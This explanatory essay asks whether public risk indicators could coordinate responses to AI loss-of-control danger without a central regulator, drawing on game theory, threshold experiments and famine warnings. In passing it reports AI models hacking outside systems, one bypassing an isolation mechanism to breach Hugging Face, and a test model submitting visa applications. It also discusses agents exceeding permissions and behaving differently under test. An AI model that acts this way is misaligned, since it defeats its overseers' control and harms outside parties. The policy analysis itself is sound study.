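# Can openly shared risk indicators coordinate responses to AI danger without a central regulator?

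## What a shared risk indicator is and who would act on it

A risk indicator is a measurement that an organization publishes regularly because it thinks the measurement rises or falls with a danger. For example, famine monitors publish child malnutrition rates, and central banks publish figures on credit growth. Artificial intelligence has few settled indicators of this kind. The danger many researchers would most like to track is that people might lose control of AI systems.

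Suppose a shared risk indicator existed and its value doubled within three months. No authority can order all the frontier AI companies, meaning the companies that train the most capable models, to stop. The response would have to come from decentralised actors, such as companies, states, investors, insurers and customers, who decide for themselves and answer to no common authority. Each would need to believe the indicator and have a reason to act on it even though the others might not.

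### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer constrain, correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. Researchers differ on what counts. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, defines it as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because that definition includes harm, an AI system that evaded its monitors for an afternoon and damaged nothing would be a borderline case or fall outside it. An early warning ought to count such harmless escapes too.

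*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, surveys competing definitions of "loss of control". Some writers mean any loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others mean only a situation with no clear path back. Writers also disagree about whether the term covers failures that already happen in current systems or applies only to superintelligent ones. Apollo Research found that definitions from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity did not help, because they vary just as much and fit AI agents badly.

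Apollo Research therefore used scenarios instead of definitions. It reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios and compared them by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From this it distinguished three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, but less economic damage than the threshold US agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

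A running count of strict losses of control would not be useful. An indicator has to rely largely on deviations, which assumes that small failures foreshadow large ones, and that assumption may not hold. Apollo Research describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system has enough capability, resources and permissions that a single trigger could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Such a state could last for years without an incident, so a sensible set of indicators would also track what AI systems are able and permitted to do.

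### From an observation to an action

A hypothetical indicator, the breakout rate, shows how many things must work for a shared indicator to coordinate a response. It is the number of times, per million hours of work, that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools on its own) acts outside the permissions its operators gave it. A maintainer, the body that collects, checks and publishes an indicator, issues the rate every month for each frontier company. Every company has announced that if its rate passes three, it will disconnect its agents from the internet until it finds the cause. Three is the threshold, the value at which something should happen, and disconnection is the pre-agreed response, an action to which an actor has committed in advance.

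The chain begins with an observation. For example, an agent opens a connection to an outside server, a monitoring program flags it, and an engineer confirms that nobody had authorised the connection. This step fails when nobody is watching, or when a model behaves differently under test. Somani and colleagues point out that detection depends on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checking, and that people can run and modify open-source models with little oversight.

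Measurement turns the observations into a rate, and here simple arithmetic can mislead. If λ is the true rate of breakouts and *d* is the share of them that a company detects and reports, the published figure is

*r* = λ × *d*.

Company A has 5 breakouts per million hours and catches 80% of them, so it publishes a rate of 4. Company B has 6 and catches 5%, so it publishes a rate of 0.3 and looks about thirteen times safer, despite having more breakouts. If the threshold is 3, only Company A has to disconnect its agents. A falling rate is also ambiguous, since it can mean fewer breakouts or worse monitoring.

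Someone then has to publish the figure. A company may withhold a bad one, or the maintainer may issue it months late. Unlike a private report, publication can also create common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a reporting system, planned by the US government, that should give it early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks at AI companies. Unless officials pass those warnings on, rival companies and insurers will learn nothing from them.

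Setting the threshold means trading false alarms against missed alarms. If it is too low, it produces false alarms, which are warnings of harm that would not have happened even without a response. If companies disconnect their agents in time and nothing happens, the warning may have been correct, although it looks like a mistake from outside. If the threshold is too high, harm can come without a warning, which is a missed alarm. The problem for AI is more basic, because Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on which warning signs are best.

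Executives may fail to act on a warning even when it is correct and timely. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On that account, people inside the company had seen the danger, and the failure came when executives decided how to respond.

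Finally, the action itself may fail. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Cutting agents off from the internet, the response in the invented example, may not work either. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

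Some problems, such as gaming, are not confined to one link. Gaming means improving the value of an indicator without reducing the danger it stands for. A company could lower its breakout rate by switching off monitors, or by widening its agents' permissions so that fewer actions fall outside them. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The common short form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

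Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond less strongly or more slowly to warnings after many earlier ones proved false or needed no action. An indicator's credibility is how willing other people are to act as though it were true. It depends on the maintainer's record and on whether the maintainer gains from a particular answer, so a company that grades itself will struggle to convince its rivals even when it is honest.

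### Who could act, and how

AI companies can act most directly, by delaying a release, restricting their own use of a model or pausing training, and nothing technical prevents them from doing so tomorrow. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) makes this point about the September 2026 statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk that AI development needs to slow down. It lists the obstacles as domestic and foreign competition, profit, and resistance from President Trump. The industry's own proposals therefore depend on companies acting together and, to some extent, on regulation.

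Governments can inspect, restrict or forbid AI within their own territory, and they can stop buying it. Customers can switch suppliers or restrict how they use AI. Apollo Research recommends limiting the settings in which organisations use AI, the tools they connect to it and the permissions they grant. A power company that saw a worrying indicator could withdraw an agent's access to its control systems that day, without waiting for the developer or a regulator.

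Insurers could respond to an indicator by raising premiums or excluding losses caused by AI agents, and investors could demand a higher return or refuse to fund the next round. Whether investors would do this is uncertain. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. That valuation is the company's own ambition, so it does not show how investors weigh the warning. A general warning is also a poor test of how investors would respond to an indicator, because it isn't updated from month to month. OpenAI put off its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions" while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

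Employees see the evidence before anyone else. They can raise it internally, go to the authorities or resign in public. The September calls for a slowdown followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who gave a dire warning about AI, which suggests that one credible person can sometimes partly substitute for an indicator. But resigning requires personal sacrifice, and nobody can do it every month. Somani and colleagues want governments to set up disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers.

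### The authority that exists at the end of 2026

"No central regulator" means that no body has authority over all frontier developers, though some laws still apply. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Apollo Research counts it among the laws and codes that already refer to loss of control.

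The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August). These powers cover foreign companies that offer models in Europe, but they may not cover everything that happens before a model goes on sale. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption exempts internal testing from the law (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, The Next Web, October). That gap would matter because many of the incidents companies have disclosed began in test environments.

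In the United States, federal policy rests on voluntary commitments. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a review of frontier models before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain.) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

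- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs

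Trump called the accord "morally binding". *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord carries no penalties and at first had no timeline, and that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, although their leaders attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. In December, the six companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord covers how each company monitors itself, and its four commitments include no shared measurement and no threshold at which the signatories would act together.

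The Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force that oversees this work, took a harder tone in October, when it told companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their products. It did so because an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) calls the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, held that same week.

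The arrangement may be less voluntary in practice than the text of the June order suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Their account and the order's text could both be accurate, because a company that depends on official goodwill may wait for approval that no statute requires. American developers would then face an authority that is real but informal and hard to predict.

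Three proposals in Congress would give it a legal basis, but none has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act contains the approval requirement. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

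The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to giving an indicator legal force. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to order halts almost at once, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start. Even the strongest of these bills would leave the regulation of Chinese developers largely to Beijing. A joint authority seems unlikely, since Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

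### Three claims for shared indicators

Advocates of shared indicators can mean different things, and evidence for a modest claim is often mistaken for evidence of an ambitious one. The modest claim is that people learn something true and new about a danger from a published measurement while there is still time to use it. An indicator can inform people in this way without changing anyone's behaviour.

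A stronger claim is that indicators coordinate actors, meaning that publishing the number leads those with no common authority to do together what none would have done alone. Simultaneous action does not prove this, because several actors may respond to the same frightening event and would have done so without any indicator. The executives who called for a slowdown in September may have been responding in this way. They also only made statements, which is much easier than pausing.

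The most ambitious claim is that indicators can replace enforcement. This would require actors to respect a threshold even when they would gain by ignoring it and nobody has the power to punish them. The threat of losing reputation, customers or funding might be enough pressure. Past cases are easy to misread because a ministry, central bank or court often backed the published number, so actors who seemed to be responding to a warning may have been obeying a regulator.

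## When a public warning changes what rivals do

Whether companies act together on a warning depends partly on what each would gain by ignoring it while the others slow down. A game with two companies and invented payoffs illustrates how much this gain matters. Suppose that further development is dangerous, and that each company must choose whether to slow down or continue before it knows what the other has chosen.

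| | Company B slows | Company B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **Company A continues** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The points stand for everything a company's managers care about, including profit and their own share of a disaster. Let *p* be the probability, in Company A's eyes, that Company B will slow down. If A slows, it gets 4 points with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, an average of 4*p*. If it continues, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 1 with probability 1 − *p*, an average of 1 + 2*p*. Slowing is better when

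4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, which means *p* > 1/2.

B makes the same calculation. Both companies slow if each thinks the other is more than 50% likely to slow, and both continue if each thinks the chance is below 50%. Either outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither company can do better by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both companies would prefer to slow together, and only doubt about whether the other will slow prevents them.

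Before a warning, the companies may think danger unlikely, and then each has good reason to expect the other to carry on. Suppose that when development is in fact safe, slowing costs a company 2 points whatever its rival does. If *q* is the probability of danger, slowing pays only when

*p* > 1/2 + (1 − *q*)/*q*.

At *q* = 50%, the right-hand side is 150%, which no probability can exceed, so both companies continue. If a public warning raises *q* to 90%, it drops to about 61%, and two companies that trust each other reasonably well will slow down.

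Suppose the payoff for continuing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the company would capture the market for good. In the dangerous state, continuing is then worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, while slowing is still worth 4*p*. Continuing is worth 1 point more whatever A believes about B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies continue and get 1 each, although each would get 4 if both slowed. A more accurate indicator cannot help, because continuing is worth more even when the danger is certain. But if lawsuits, lost customers or a fine took 2 points from a company that continued alone, its payoff would fall back to 3 and a warning could work again.

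Much of the debate about AI races is over which of these games the players are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the prisoner's dilemma case for racing and then disputes it. It argues that racing increases several risks, makes opponents more likely to race too, and may bring smaller rewards than its supporters think. If that is right, 5 is too high a figure for the company that continues alone.

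### Why an announcement does more than a private report

Suppose Company A receives the warning that lifts *q* to 90% as a confidential report and thinks there is an even chance that B has received it too. B will continue if it hasn't received the report, so *p* is at most 50%. A would stop only if *p* reached 61%, so it continues.

Suppose instead that A knows B has the report, but also knows B thinks there is only a 50% chance that A has it. B then reasons as A did before and continues, so A continues too. Both companies know that danger is 90% likely, but neither acts on it. Further private messages only move the doubt up a level. A public announcement removes the doubt if each company sees the other hear it, because the warning then becomes common knowledge.

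Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, cite a parallel in advertising from the economist Michael Chwe. Advertisers pay more per viewer when the audience is large, and the products they advertise this way tend to have a prominent social side, so buyers care whether other people have seen the advertisement.

Common knowledge of the danger is still not enough to produce the 61%. Two companies can hear the same announcement and believe it, yet each expect the other to carry on, which makes carrying on the sensible choice for both. They need another reason to expect restraint, such as a promise made in advance.

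Publicity also has a cost, which is the subject of Morris and Shin's own result. In their model, people want to act in line with the true state of the world and also in line with one another. Each person has a private estimate of the truth, and everyone sees one public signal. Let *P* be the precision of the public signal, *Q* the precision of the private estimates (precision is one divided by the variance of the errors), and *k* the weight, between 0 and 1, that people put on matching others. Each person then gives the public signal a weight of

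*P* / (*P* + (1 − *k*)*Q*).

If nobody cares about matching, *k* is 0 and the formula gives the public signal the weight a statistician would choose, which is 50% when public and private signals are equally precise. With *k* = 0.75, that weight rises to 80%. The extra weight is reasonable because the public signal is the better guide to what other people will do, but any error in it pushes everyone the same way.

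A poor public signal can therefore be worse than none. If *k* = 0.75 and private estimates are sixteen times as precise as the public signal, people give the signal 20% of the weight when its precision justifies only about 6%. Their average squared error is then 28% larger than if they had never seen it.

Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, objected that this happens only in very special circumstances. In the model, a small improvement in the public signal does harm only when *P* < (2*k* − 1)(1 − *k*)*Q*. The product of the two brackets is never more than 1/8, so the signal must be less than an eighth as precise as people's private information to do harm. When the two are equally precise, people are better off with the signal than without it. Morris, Shin and Tong, in their reply of the same title, treat the dispute as being about how large the effect is in practice.

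AI companies may be one of the special cases. They can see their own logs and unreleased models, and a published index could easily be much cruder than this private information. A company that had seen worrying signs might then discount them because the index was low and its rivals were carrying on, so reassuring readings would be as much of a problem as alarming ones. However, Morris and Shin's measure of welfare gives no value to people acting alike. Slowing together is very valuable in the two-company game, so their model probably overstates the harm from a shared signal about AI.

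### Experiments with a danger line

Economists and biologists have run laboratory games in which a group risks losing money unless its members together pay enough to avert a disaster. Many are modelled on the game in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), by Milinski, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues. Groups of six students played ten rounds. Each student started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 per round into a common account. If the group reached €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost everything with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

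Half of the ten groups that faced a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%. The poor results at lower risk are easy to explain. A student who paid a fair share kept €20, while one in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €20 at a 50% risk and €36 at 10%. At 90%, a student in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4, so cooperation was plainly worth it, but half of the groups still failed.

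They may have lacked communication. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten and let each student propose a group target and pledge a contribution before paying. Neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

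When players knew that the line was at 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the line but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. When Barrett and Dannenberg told players only that the line lay somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, average purchases fell from about 151 chips to 77. Only one group reduced its chance of disaster at all, to 93%, and it still suffered the loss.

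Hiding the line turned a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma because it reduced what a member gains by buying one more chip. If the line is known to be 150 and 149 chips have been bought, the last chip costs €1 and saves its buyer €15. If the line could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, an extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays, so the buyer spends €1 to get back €0.20. The ten members together get €2 from that chip, so the group does best if everyone buys, but each member does better by leaving the buying to the others.

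The same calculation shows how precise a warning has to be. If the range is *W* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth €15/*W* + €0.05 to its buyer, which exceeds its price only when *W* is below 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested that prediction on 500 more students, with ten groups for each range, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

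| Where the line could be | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

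The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When the range was five chips wider at each end, no group succeeded. Trust also disappeared, since students made pledges in every version but mostly kept them only in versions where doing so also served their own interest.

These students faced the same uncertainty throughout. A real warning arrives late, after people have formed habits and spent money. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested that situation in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. At the University of Western Australia, 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six, much like the 2008 one. Most groups at first knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. At round 6, without notice, some learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and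 $132.

The wide warning had no measurable effect. Groups that received it had a 38% chance of avoiding disaster on average, against 42% for groups with no warning and 90% for groups that knew from the start where the line was. The narrow warning raised contributions in the second half of the game to the level of the fully informed groups, and the chance of avoiding disaster rose to 61%. The rise in contributions was statistically significant, but the improvement in the chance of avoiding disaster was not, with only ten groups in each version of the game.

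Even after the narrow warning, only two groups in ten paid the $132 that would have made them safe. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, and so accepted roughly a 50% chance of disaster to save $2 each. Companies that agree on a limit in the middle of an estimated danger zone would make the same choice.

Some evidence suggests that a warning works better when combined with other measures. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a compulsory halfway target modestly improved a group's chance of reaching the final one. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. The messages helped cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind, but had no effect on true free riders.

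When people know where a dangerous threshold is and that it is close, fear of crossing it restrains them as a regulator would. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* sets out the theory behind these experiments, that the threat of a natural catastrophe in effect enforces the agreement.

Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that when countries cannot locate the danger threshold precisely enough, they need to create their own means of enforcement. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that have not joined.

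### Information about danger and information about rivals

In all of these games, players learn more about a shared danger. A published AI measurement may also reveal who is ahead, which can have the opposite effect. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The model also includes enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team does not mind losing, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster.

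In the two-team model with full enmity and *μ* = 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if both know everything. A team that knows its rival is close behind also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. For a team that knows neither capability, the same cut only slightly improves its chance of winning and raises the risk of disaster if it wins.

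More openness can reduce the risk in this model. With enmity at one half and *μ* = 1, the risk falls from 56% when teams know only their own capabilities to 42% when they also know each other's. The risk is still lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, but no AI company can choose that case because each can at least test its own models.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about openness. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and that risk stays the same or rises as its lead over safety widens. "Pacing" means keeping development level with safety.

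The outcome depends on how high the risk is. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a share of full development speed. If the risk of disaster per unit of time, suitably averaged, is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing at all times is not an equilibrium. Between these limits, both can be equilibria. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

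Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where the risk is 0.9 and both firms would be better off if both paced. If its rival never slows down, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down temporarily and 0.3448 by racing, so it races. The firms in this case know the risk from the start, but the result suggests that a credible warning that raised the perceived risk from 0.4 to 0.9 would make joint restraint possible but not certain, as in the two-company game with a payoff of 3.

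In a model where firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, pacing survives at intermediate risk only if the delay before deployment is short, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a large lead before its rival can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a related problem when firms cannot clearly see whether a rival has stopped. High risk makes each firm willing to stop only if the other does, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the other will give up first.

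The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, in which teams set their safety levels once and nobody can punish a rival afterwards. Knowing a rival's position is then useful only for beating it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits over time and can answer a rival's acceleration with their own, so seeing each other's progress makes the threat of retaliation effective. AI companies release models repeatedly and can respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit them better, unless one company expects a lead so decisive that no response would matter.

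An experiment with human players suggests that publishing a league table carries the same risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had players choose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum private risk, and linked unsafe choices to falling behind. A league table would show some companies every month that they were behind.

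Information about the technology can also help or hinder coordination. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries choosing between a pause and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Certainty about the capability needed for superintelligence may encourage a confident front-runner to race, while uncertainty leaves neither side sure of winning. A company that announces a dangerous new ability in its model also reveals that the ability is achievable, and rivals may speed up in response, the possibility that gives *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) its title. An indicator of escapes or failed shutdowns would reveal less than a measure of raw capability, which some companies now want to use for a common limit.

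### From students to companies and states

The students in these experiments had little money at stake, with an average payout of about $20 in Hurlstone and colleagues' study. The students were also more generous than pure self-interest predicts. In the Magdeburg game with a hidden line, groups should in theory have bought no chips, but they bought 77 on average. A company board that answers to shareholders might be less generous. However, companies also have advantages, since they deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts and hire inspectors.

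The most serious difference is that players knew the experimenters were telling the truth, so they never had to wonder whether the disaster was real, who had calculated the range or whether a rival had helped to choose it. With AI, as Somani and colleagues found, there are no clear thresholds for an emergency response, and companies disagree about how dangerous their models are. The companies' position is closer to the game with a range of 100 to 200 than to any version in which cooperation held.

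The precision that Barrett and Dannenberg's students needed, a range of about a tenth of the threshold, depends on the payoffs. The range has to be narrower than the loss divided by the net cost of one more unit of effort, so a loss of €150 instead of €15 would have allowed a range of 158 chips. A disaster that would destroy a company could therefore justify restraint on much vaguer evidence. But the relevant loss is the decision-maker's own, and a company may weigh only its share of a catastrophe that affects everyone. A state bears more of the harm to its own people, though it may also value winning more.

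Companies could instead agree on their own line, so they would all know where it is. But crossing it slightly would do no damage in itself, so companies would lack the fear that kept the Magdeburg students to their pledges. Some other penalty would have to replace that fear.

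## Famine warnings

Famine monitors have published warnings for four decades, but no authority can order donors or governments to act on them. The monitors must also persuade people that the danger is real, which the experimenters in Magdeburg did not have to do.

### How analysts classify hunger

The US government created the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, after famines in Ethiopia and Sudan. Its analysts combine satellite images, climate data, crop reports and food prices into forecasts that often reach six to nine months ahead, which leaves time to ship food. Contractors do the work, and until 2025 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for it. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that USAID used the forecasts in 2024 to choose towns and counties in Sudan's Nuba Mountains for food airdrops.

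The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a common scale for the severity of hunger, maintained by a consortium of 19 organisations. Governments and aid agencies use it to direct about $6 billion of aid a year, according to *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025). In each country, a working group of analysts from UN agencies, charities and national institutions meets two to four times a year. It studies household surveys of what people eat and how they cope with shortages, along with data on prices, fighting and weather. These measures often indicate different levels of severity, so the analysts debate them in private until they agree on how severe hunger is in each area and how many people it affects. FEWS NET uses the same scale but doesn't need the host government's agreement.

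The five phases are minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. From phase 3, crisis, the IPC calls for urgent action. As a guide, USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022) puts acute malnutrition at 10 to 15% in phase 3 and 15 to 30% in phase 4. Famine, phase 5, has three numerical conditions:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished
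- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease

In a district of 100,000 people, the last condition means 20 deaths a day, or 2% of the population in 100 days. Monitors do not announce a famine until a Famine Review Committee of independent experts has examined the evidence (FEWS NET, 2024). If the evidence establishes only two of the three conditions, the committee can still find "famine with reasonable evidence" when other information suggests that the area has probably met the third.

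A forecast can therefore be early, but a famine classification necessarily comes late because it depends on malnutrition and deaths that have already occurred. Individual households can be starving before their area qualifies. According to Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025), the IPC can place such households in phase 5 while their area remains in a lower phase.

### Somalia in 2011

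FEWS NET first warned of drought in Somalia in August 2010. Over the following months, it and a UN food security unit issued 16 increasingly serious warnings in addition to their regular reports (FEWS NET, *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity*, 2013). In December, regional analysts called for action to protect livelihoods before more expensive life-saving aid became necessary. On 15 March 2011, FEWS NET predicted localised famine in southern Somalia in the worst case, according to the nutrition network ENN. The rains then failed, and on 20 July the United Nations declared famine in two regions, southern Bakool and Lower Shabelle (UNPOS, 2011). By September, it had extended the declaration to four more areas.

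Donors barely reacted until July. Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings to agencies and donors before the famine declaration. Yet funding stayed below the level of recent years, and aid agencies did not increase their requests. Donors had given $309 million by 20 July and $625 million a month later, so they gave more in that month than in the previous seven.

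About 120,000 people had died before the famine declaration, according to The Week's *How famine killed 133,000 kids in Somalia* and Inter Press Service's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017). Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, estimate that the emergency caused 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them among children under five. The deaths before the declaration were about 47% of that total, which is their preferred estimate. Other assumptions about normal mortality lower it to as few as 143,000. Excess deaths began to rise in October 2010, two months after the first warning and nine months before the declaration.

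Donors learned little from the declaration that they had not already heard in briefings, but it made the danger public in a word everyone understood. The jump in funding fits the argument that common knowledge moves people to act when private knowledge does not. However, deaths were near their peak in July, and donors may have been reacting to those.

Bailey interviewed 30 people who worked for donors, aid agencies and warning systems to find out why nobody had acted sooner. Officials feared that if they funded a response and no crisis followed, others could trace the wasted money to them and their careers might suffer. They worried less about acting too late. If a forecast gives a 60% chance of famine, early aid may be an excellent use of money, but the official who approves it still faces a 40% chance of having to explain why it was unnecessary. FEWS NET similarly concluded in *When early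 warning is not enough* (2012) that better warnings would not prevent such emergencies without incentives for early action.

Somalia had also been in crisis for so long that its warnings no longer stood out. One aid worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". The earlier red maps had shown real hunger, but their repetition still led to alarm fatigue.

Willing donors also struggled to deliver aid because the Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled the famine areas and had banned most major international charities and the UN's World Food Programme. In Bailey's view, donors' anti-terrorism rules, designed to keep aid out of the group's hands, made delay inevitable. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, conclude that the war and the tactics of those fighting it, including foreign governments, were the main factor that turned a food crisis into famine.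 Earlier funding would have saved lives, but some of it might not have reached the people who were starving.

### Somalia in 2017

Drought returned, and in late 2016 monitors warned that famine was likely in 2017 if the drought continued. This time the Somali government, donors and aid agencies started to respond before any famine was declared. After a famine alert in January 2017, they greatly increased funding and programmes, and by May they had expanded their plan to cover 5.5 million people, according to CALP Network's *Evaluation of the 2017 Somalia Humanitarian Cash-Based Response*. Britain gave £170 million that year, and a review for its aid department, DFID, credits it with encouraging other donors to act.

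The United Nations did not declare a famine in Somalia in 2017. *The 2017 pre-famine response in Somalia* (Clayton, Ibrahim and Yusuf, 2019) found the response much better organised than in 2011. Some donors had given money for several years at a time and let agencies redirect it as conditions changed. Interviewees still considered the response late because they thought agencies should have adapted their programmes on a large scale in 2016.

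Factors other than the warning also contributed. Clayton and colleagues found that fresh memories of the 2011 famine clearly influenced the response. Development Initiatives' *Managing recurrent disaster related shocks and supporting resilience options* lists other differences: al-Shabaab restricted aid less, communities were better prepared, and families made better use of cash aid and money from relatives abroad. The warnings of 2010 and 2011 had also been timely and specific, so the quality of the warning cannot explain why the outcomes differed so much, and the main change was in people's willingness and ability to act.

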